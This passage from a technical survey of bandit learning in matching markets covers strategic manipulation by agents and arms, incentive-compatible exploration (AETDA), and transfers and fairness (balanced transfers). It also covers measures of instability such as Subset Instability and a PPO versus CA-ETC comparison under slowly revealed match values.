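| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | arm 1 | arm 3 | arm 2 |
| Agent 2 | arm 2 | arm 1 | arm 3 |
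| Agent 3 | arm 1 | arm 3 | arm 2 |
| Arm 1 | agent 2 | agent 1 | agent 3 |
| Arm 2 | agent 3 | agent 2 | agent 1 |
| Arm 3 | agent 3 | agent 1 | agent 2 |

The only stable matching gives each agent the arm with its own number. Agent 3 would rather have arm 1, which ranks it last. It can still get arm 1 by repeating a cycle of three rounds. If the other agents have learned their preferences and nobody repeats a choice at random, the cycle looks like this:

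| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gets arm 1 | tries arm 2 and loses | gets arm 2 |
| 2 | tries arm 1 and loses | avoids arm 2 and gets arm 1 | gets arm 3 |
| 3 | avoids arms 1 and 3, tries arm 2 and loses | gets arm 2 | gets arm 1 |

In round 1, agent 3 takes arm 2, which it doesn't want, to push agent 2 towards arm 1. Agent 2 then takes arm 1 from agent 1. In round 3, agent 1 avoids arm 1 because it saw agent 2 there, but agent 2 has gone back to arm 2, so arm 1 is free.

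Suppose agent 3's mean rewards for arms 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The cycle raises its average reward from 0.2 to 0.4 per round. Random repetition disrupts some of its attempts to get arm 1, but if the other agents repeat a choice with probability 0.1, agent 3 still succeeds in at least 73% of them and earns about 0.32 per round. Over a million rounds, this adds roughly 119,000 to its total reward, while agent 1 gets its favourite arm much less often.

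With the UCB platform, agent 3's gain in the same market would be at most of order log T, because agent 3 could hold arm 1 only while another agent was misranking its arms. Here agent 1 ranks its arms correctly but leaves arm 1 because it expects to lose a conflict there, so learning more about rewards will not stop the exploitation.

### Free-riding on joint exploration

In explore-then-Gale–Shapley, agents rotate through the arms until every agent has signalled that its ranking is finished. Kong and Li (2024) point out in *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* that an agent can keep the rotation going forever by never sending this signal.

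The α-reducible market from the section on stable regret shows who would want to. Agent 2's stable match there is its least preferred arm:

| | Means for arms 1, 2 and 3 | Reward from stable match | Average reward in rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| Agent 3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

Agent 2 gains about 167,000 by staying silent for a million rounds, while agent 1 loses about 400,000 and agent 3 loses about 167,000. The other two agents can't prove that agent 2 is cheating, because an honest agent with two nearly equal arms would also stay silent for a long time. A deadline would end the rotation, but it might force an honest agent to submit a wrong ranking.

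Adaptive Gale–Shapley, which postpones proposals until every agent has found its best arm, appears to have the same weakness.

### Exploration that does not wait for everyone

Kong and Li's remedy lets each agent move on as soon as it has found its favourite arm. They develop it for markets in which an arm can take several agents, such as workers learning about employers with several vacancies each. Each arm has a fixed number of places and fills them with the agents it ranks highest among those that choose it. In such a market, an agent and an arm form a blocking pair if the agent prefers the arm to its current match and the arm either has a free place or prefers the agent to one it has accepted.

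The method is called adaptively explore-then-deferred-acceptance (AETDA), after another name for the Gale–Shapley algorithm. With a platform, it works as follows:

1. Each agent has a list of open arms, which at first contains all of them, and tries them in rotation.
2. When one arm's confidence interval lies above those of all the other open arms, the agent reports this arm as its favourite and stays with it.
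3. If agents that an arm prefers have reported it and can fill all its places, the arm closes to every lower-ranked agent.
4. An agent that loses its favourite in this way explores its remaining open arms.

In the market above, agent 2 can no longer delay the others. Agent 1 reports arm 1, which closes to agents 2 and 3. Agent 3 then reports arm 2, which closes to agent 2. Only arm 3 is left for agent 2, whether or not it has reported a favourite.

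Kong and Li prove that no agent can get a better final match by misreporting when all the others follow the method. If an agent reports a false favourite, the one-shot result about Gale–Shapley applies. If it pretends not to know its favourite, it only delays its proposals, and the order of proposals doesn't affect the final matching.

The theorem covers the final match but not the reward collected before it. An agent that never reports has no final match, so the theorem does not rule out gaining by staying silent. Suppose agent 3 in Liu and colleagues' three-agent market truly prefers arm 1 to arm 3, with means of 0.9 and 0.2. If everyone reports honestly, it ends up with arm 3. If it stays silent, agents 1 and 2 settle on arms 1 and 2. Agent 3 can then no longer get arm 2, but it can still get arm 1, which prefers it to agent 1. In every three rounds, agent 3's rotation gives it arm 1 once,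 arm 3 once and nothing once. It therefore averages 0.37 per round instead of 0.2 for as long as it keeps exploring.

AETDA's bound on optimal regret is also much larger than that of explore-then-Gale–Shapley. With C places in total, it is of order

N × min(N, K) × C log T/Δ²

With five agents, five arms with one place each, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the full bound allows about 8.3 million lost rounds, more than are played, so it guarantees nothing at this horizon. The corresponding bound for explore-then-Gale–Shapley was 332,000. Kong and Li describe a version of AETDA that needs no platform and at most doubles the regret, but agents must be able to see who got each arm.

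Some arms have preferences over groups of agents. In an example that Kong and Li take from Roth and Sotomayor, an arm prefers agent 3 to agent 2 if it can have only one of them, but its favourite pair is agents 1 and 2. For such markets, Kong and Li require only that when one agent becomes unavailable, an arm keeps the other agents it had chosen. Their method has the arms propose and guarantees pessimal regret of order NK log T/Δ², but it has no guarantee against strategic behaviour. It moves to the next stage only when every agent has stayed with one arm for two rounds, so an agent that keeps switching could hold up the others.

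### Arms that act strategically

Arms can also gain by deviating. If the agents propose in the two-agent market from the background, each arm gets its second choice. Suppose arm 1 rejects agent 1. Agent 1 then proposes to arm 2, which prefers it and rejects agent 2. Agent 2 then proposes to arm 1. Both arms now have their first choice, and both agents have their pessimal matches. By the Dubins–Freedman theorem, an arm can't gain in this way if there is only one stable matching.

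Mirfakhar and colleagues' method lets a firm leave a post vacant to correct a hiring mistake. The firm could also do this to steer the market towards a matching it prefers, and applicants couldn't tell the difference because they don't see its estimates. The researchers call a method incentive compatible for one side if it leads to that side's best stable matching. Their decentralized methods meet this definition when there is only one stable matching, but fail it for both firms and applicants when there are several. The definition is also limited because it leaves out what a firm or applicant might gain by deviating before the market settles.

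According to *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, Zhang and Fang (2024) study arms that try to maximize their own rewards while still learning. An arm's acceptances are unreliable while it learns, but the agents' optimal regret is still of order log T if the arms' behaviour meets a rationality condition.

In *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025), each matched pair plays a zero-sum game, in which one partner gains what the other loses, so an agent's reward from an arm also depends on how both of them play. An algorithm that treats uncertain options optimistically, as UCB does, achieves sublinear regret. The agents' rewards approach what they would earn under optimal play, but their strategies may keep changing.

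The survey calls incentives under-explored and also warns of attacks, such as bidders creating fake identities to mislead a learning platform. The guarantees for UCB rankings, conflict-avoiding UCB and AETDA hold only if at most one agent deviates, so they don't cover a participant who controls several agents.

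## Whether stability is the right aim: transfers, fairness and total welfare

Researchers who measure regret against a stable match assume that agents ought to end up in a stable matching. But a stable matching can give the participants far less in total than an unstable one. The market that earlier showed the difference from multi-player bandits is an example. The arms now earn rewards too:

| Pair | Agent's reward | Arm's reward | Sum |
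|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 and arm 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Agent 1 and arm 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Agent 2 and arm 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Agent 2 and arm 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The only stable matching gives each agent the arm with its own number, for a total of 1.6. If the agents swapped arms, the total would be 2.3, because agent 2 would gain 0.8 and agent 1 would lose 0.1.

The case for the stable matching is that agent 1 and arm 1 would both be worse off after the swap, and they may be able to undo it. If a labour platform keeps an employer and a worker apart, they can arrange the job between themselves. The platform then loses both of them and no longer gets the higher total that the swap was meant to produce. This argument is weaker where nobody can leave, as when computing jobs share servers that one company controls.

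### What stability in every round costs

*Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners* (Cen and Shah, 2022) starts from a conflict that Liu and colleagues found in their UCB platform. A platform that keeps every matching stable under the submitted rankings can't guarantee every agent low optimal regret. In Liu and colleagues' three-agent market, agent 3 overrates arm 1, and arm 1 prefers agent 3 to agent 1. The matching that gives all three agents their true first choice then has a blocking pair under the submitted rankings. That matching is stable under the true preferences, but the platform can't use it, whichever side proposes.

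The ETC platform gives up stability during exploration, which keeps agent-optimal regret logarithmic if the gap is known. But exploration can take nearly half of all rounds, and participants who already know of a better partner have reason to leave then.

Cen and Shah's version of the conflict is stricter because they count the regret of both sides. In the two-agent market from the background, agent 1's best stable partner is arm 1, but arm 1's best stable partner is agent 2. One of them misses its best partner in every round even if everybody knows all the preferences, so more exploration can't help. An ETC platform on which the agents propose would leave the arms with optimal regret proportional to T.

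### Letting partners share the value of a match

Cen and Shah's answer is to add costs and transfers. A transfer moves reward from one partner to the other, while a cost is simply lost to whoever bears it. Neither has to be money: a cost can be effort, for example. Both sides of the market are learning, and the platform announces its rules before the first round. Each round then goes as follows:

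1. Every participant reports its UCB score for each possible partner.
2. The platform calculates what each participant would get from each partner: the score, minus any cost, plus any transfer it would receive.
3. The platform runs the Gale–Shapley algorithm on these payoffs.
4. The partners observe their rewards, bear the costs and make the transfers.

Cen and Shah set four aims for the platform:

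- **Stability:** no matching has a blocking pair under the payoffs calculated from that round's scores.
- **Low regret:** every participant's optimal regret, after costs and transfers, is of order log T.
- **Fairness:** it never happens that some participants have regret of order log T while the regret of others grows faster.
- **High welfare:** in every round, the sum of all payoffs is at least a fixed share of the largest possible sum.

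This is a weak notion of fairness. A platform on which everybody's regret grows in proportion to T would count as fair. So would both of Xu and colleagues' schedules, although one gives agent 3 a hundred times as much regret as the other. If all participants have low regret, fairness follows. The welfare aim uses UCB scores instead of true means, so meeting it guarantees little about actual rewards in the early rounds.

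Cen and Shah prove that a rule called balanced transfers meets all four aims, with welfare of at least half the maximum. The partner who values the match more pays half of the difference to the other, so both end up with the average of their two scores. The proof assumes that no two pairs have the same combined score.

In the market above, agent 2 and arm 1 have the largest sum, 1.3. Agent 2 pays 0.25 to arm 1, which leaves each with 0.65. Agent 1 and arm 2 get 0.5 each without a transfer. This is the swap with a total of 2.3, and the transfer makes it stable. Agent 1 would gain 0.05 by moving to arm 1, but arm 1 would lose 0.10.

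The rule works because equal sharing makes every market α-reducible, so there is only one stable matching and participants' best stable matches don't conflict. The transfers depend on noisy scores, which could have interfered with learning, but the margins in two partners' scores cancel when the platform takes the difference. The margins are equal because each partner has met the other the same number of times.

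The guarantee of half the maximum comes from building the matching one pair at a time, starting with the largest sum. Each chosen pair can displace at most two pairs of the best matching, and neither has a larger sum. Suppose the sums are 1.00 for agent 1 with arm 1, 0.98 for agent 1 with arm 2, 0.97 for agent 2 with arm 1, and 0.02 for agent 2 with arm 2. Balanced transfers then give a total of 1.02, while the best total is 1.95.

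The rule also changes the benchmark for regret. Agent 1 earned 0.6 in the original stable matching and earns 0.5 after the swap, yet it has no regret against the new benchmark. Cen and Shah therefore don't show that every agent can have the match that was optimal without transfers.

Transfers can also make learning harder. Suppose an agent values two arms at 0.9 and 0.5, and the arms value the agent at 0.1 and 0.49. The averages for the two pairs are 0.5 and 0.495, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.005. The regret bound is of order NK² log T/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between such averages.

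Other cost rules achieve less. If all participants pay the same fraction of their scores as a cost, their rankings don't change and the original conflict remains. If they pay the whole score, every payoff is zero, so nobody can gain by leaving and every matching counts as stable. Cen and Shah conclude that a platform can keep its users without satisfying them.

Fixed prices, such as a doctor's fee that is the same for every patient, can achieve stability, low regret and fairness. But the proof relies on fees so far apart that all patients rank the doctors from cheapest to most expensive, whatever their preferences. The result is a serial dictatorship in which the cheapest doctor chooses first. This pricing rule has no welfare guarantee.

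### What it would cost to keep everyone

Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues object in *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (2021) that Cen and Shah's notion of stability is too weak, because a pair that leaves must still follow the platform's transfer rule. In the market with a total of 1.02, agent 2 gets only 0.01 and arm 1 gets 0.50, although together they could produce 0.97. If they were free to bargain, agent 2 could offer 0.60 to arm 1 and keep 0.37.

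Shapley and Shubik proved in 1971 that when all pairs can bargain freely and partners can transfer rewards to each other, only a matching with the largest total reward can be stable. Stability then doesn't conflict with maximizing total reward. Jagadeesan and colleagues name dating and college admissions as markets where partners usually can't make such transfers.

A platform that is still learning can't avoid unstable outcomes altogether, so Jagadeesan and colleagues measure how unstable each one is:

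Subset Instability = the largest value, over all groups of participants, of (the most the group could earn by matching among themselves − what the group earns now)

Both amounts are totals for the group, and current earnings include transfers. The researchers prove that this number equals the smallest total subsidy that would ensure nobody has a reason to leave. It is zero exactly when the outcome is stable.

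Their example has one customer and two providers, for whom the work is a cost:

| | Customer's value | Provider's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and provider 1 | 9 | −5 | 4 |
| Customer and provider 2 | 12 | −10 | 2 |

In a stable outcome, the customer hires provider 1 and pays between 5 and 7. Suppose that, because of estimation errors, the platform instead matches the customer with provider 2 at a price of 11. The customer and provider 2 each gain 1, and provider 1 gets nothing. The customer and provider 1 together have 1 but could have 4 if they matched with each other, so the Subset Instability is 3. The platform could keep everyone from leaving by paying 2 to the customer and 1 to provider 1.

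The loss of total reward is only 2 here, and it does not depend on prices. If a customer values a job at 2, the job costs the only provider 1, and the price is 5, total reward is as high as it can be. But the customer loses 3 and would rather leave, so the Subset Instability is 3.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' learning method again relies on optimistic scores. In each round, the platform finds the matching with the largest total UCB score, together with transfers that would make it stable if the scores were correct. The proof has three steps:

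1. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true values, no group could earn more by itself than its scores suggest.
2. The scores overstate what the group earns now by at most the widths of its members' intervals for their current partners.
3. Under the scores, no group can gain by leaving. The true instability is therefore at most the sum of those widths over all matched participants.

These are exactly the intervals that the round's rewards will narrow, so a highly unstable outcome also teaches the platform a lot. Let M be the number of participants on both sides together, and n the largest number present in any round. Up to logarithmic factors, the instability adds up over T rounds to at most the order of:

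| Preferences | Total instability |
|---|---|
| No known structure | M√(nT) |
| Depend only on the types of the two partners, with c types | c√(nT) |
| Weighted sums of d known features of the partner | d√(MnT) |

If everyone is always present, the bound on total instability without structure is M^(3/2)√T, and no method can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors. Multiplying the number of participants by 100 therefore multiplies the bound per participant by 10. With a fixed number of types, the bound per participant falls as participants are added, because the platform can apply what it learns about one participant to others of the same type.

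A more careful choice of transfers also gives a bound of order M⁵ log(MT)/Δ², where Δ is the difference in total value between the best matching and the next best. Ignoring constants, with five agents, five arms and Δ = 0.2, this bound becomes the smaller of the two only after about 180 billion rounds.

A platform may not have to pay subsidies for long. If finding an alternative costs each participant ε, the platform can charge up to roughly that much without driving anyone away. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that it makes a profit after on the order of (M/ε²) log(M/ε²) rounds, which is about 6,900 for ten participants and ε = 0.1, again ignoring constants. They assume that participants don't manipulate the feedback they give.

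### Low instability can hide a large loss

Jagadeesan and colleagues extend the measure to markets without transfers by defining a matching's instability as the smallest total subsidy that removes every blocking pair. They prove that cumulative instability on what is essentially Liu and colleagues' UCB platform is at most order M^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, however small the gaps are.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that tiny gaps can cause large losses, because an agent can lose a lot even when instability is small. In the market where agent 1 has means of 0.51 and 0.50, its mistake reduces agent 2's reward by 0.7 per round. But the only blocking pair is agent 1 and arm 1, and agent 1 would gain just 0.01 by moving. A payment of 0.01 removes the blocking pair, so the instability is at most 0.01. Agent 2 has lost far more, but it can't move to a better arm because arm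 2 prefers agent 1.

Jagadeesan and colleagues consider it an advantage that a slight change in preferences changes their measure only slightly, whereas it can make regret jump. That is a good argument for a platform worried about departures. But for agent 2 the jump is a real loss, and low instability does not prevent it. Similarly, agents 1 and 2 in Liu and colleagues' three-agent market can get their second choices indefinitely while the instability stays at zero.

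### When partners also play a game

Subset Instability can be adapted to markets where a match has no fixed reward, such as the zero-sum games in *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback*. Every matching in these games has a total reward of zero, so matchings can be judged only by their stability.

Participants rank partners by the value of the game, the average reward they can secure against a partner's best play. If an agent's game is worth 0 with arm 1 and 1 with arm 2, the agent prefers arm 2. Arm 2 then gets −1, so it will accept the match only if being unmatched is no better. The model therefore allows a nonzero value for being unmatched.

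The paper's measure, matching instability, is the smallest subsidy that removes all blocking pairs, makes nobody prefer to be alone and brings each participant's reward up to the value of its game. If all participants choose their moves using optimistic estimates, the stated bound on total instability is of order

√(T × N × K × moves per agent × moves per arm)

up to logarithmic factors. With three possible moves on each side, the bound is three times as large as with one. The paper says that the case with one move matches Jagadeesan and colleagues' bound, but their bound grows faster with the size of the market. The usual way of adding up the confidence intervals gives an extra factor of √N, which appears to be missing.

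In simulations of 50 random markets, instability was lowest when one side already knew the games and played its equilibrium strategy. When that side instead exploited its partners' mistakes, instability was at first lower than when both sides were learning, but this advantage faded as the number of participants and moves grew.

### When the value of a match emerges slowly

In all these models, a single round with a partner gives a fair sample of that partner's worth. Zong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Match*, study markets where learning a partner's worth takes time, as when a worker and a firm find out over months how well they suit each other. They call this temporally extended feedback. In their simulated market, workers and firms interview each other, form matches and can end them at any time. In the main setting, a new match yields about half its eventual value on average,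 and about 95% once the pair has been together for three rounds.

Zong and colleagues measure regret, total reward and a quantity they call friction loss. To calculate friction loss, they find the matching that would be stable if everyone's current estimates were correct, and compare its true total value with that of the truly stable matching. Friction loss measures how harmful errors in the estimates would be if a platform used those estimates to match participants, not what participants actually earn.

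They compared CA-ETC, a form of ETC for markets where both sides are learning, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In PPO, each participant learns how to interview, match and leave by trial and error over many simulated markets. The markets had five workers and five firms for 200 rounds, or 20 of each for 600 rounds.

PPO had lower regret and a higher total reward than CA-ETC in both sizes of market, but also a higher friction loss. Even in a small market with almost no noise, where one interview reveals everything, PPO had about half the regret of CA-ETC, but its friction loss was about 400, compared with close to zero for CA-ETC. PPO interviewed few partners and then stayed with promising ones, so it benefited from long matches without learning much about the rest of the market.

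The comparison favours PPO because PPO could train in advance, and because CA-ETC samples a match's reward only when the match forms, when the reward is least informative about the match's eventual value. The simulated market also avoids the conflict between the two sides. Once a worker and a firm know each other fully, they value their match equally, as under balanced transfers, so there is only one stable matching apart from ties. None of the three measures counts blocking pairs, so PPO's higher total could include matches that a worker or firm would leave if it had interviewed more widely.
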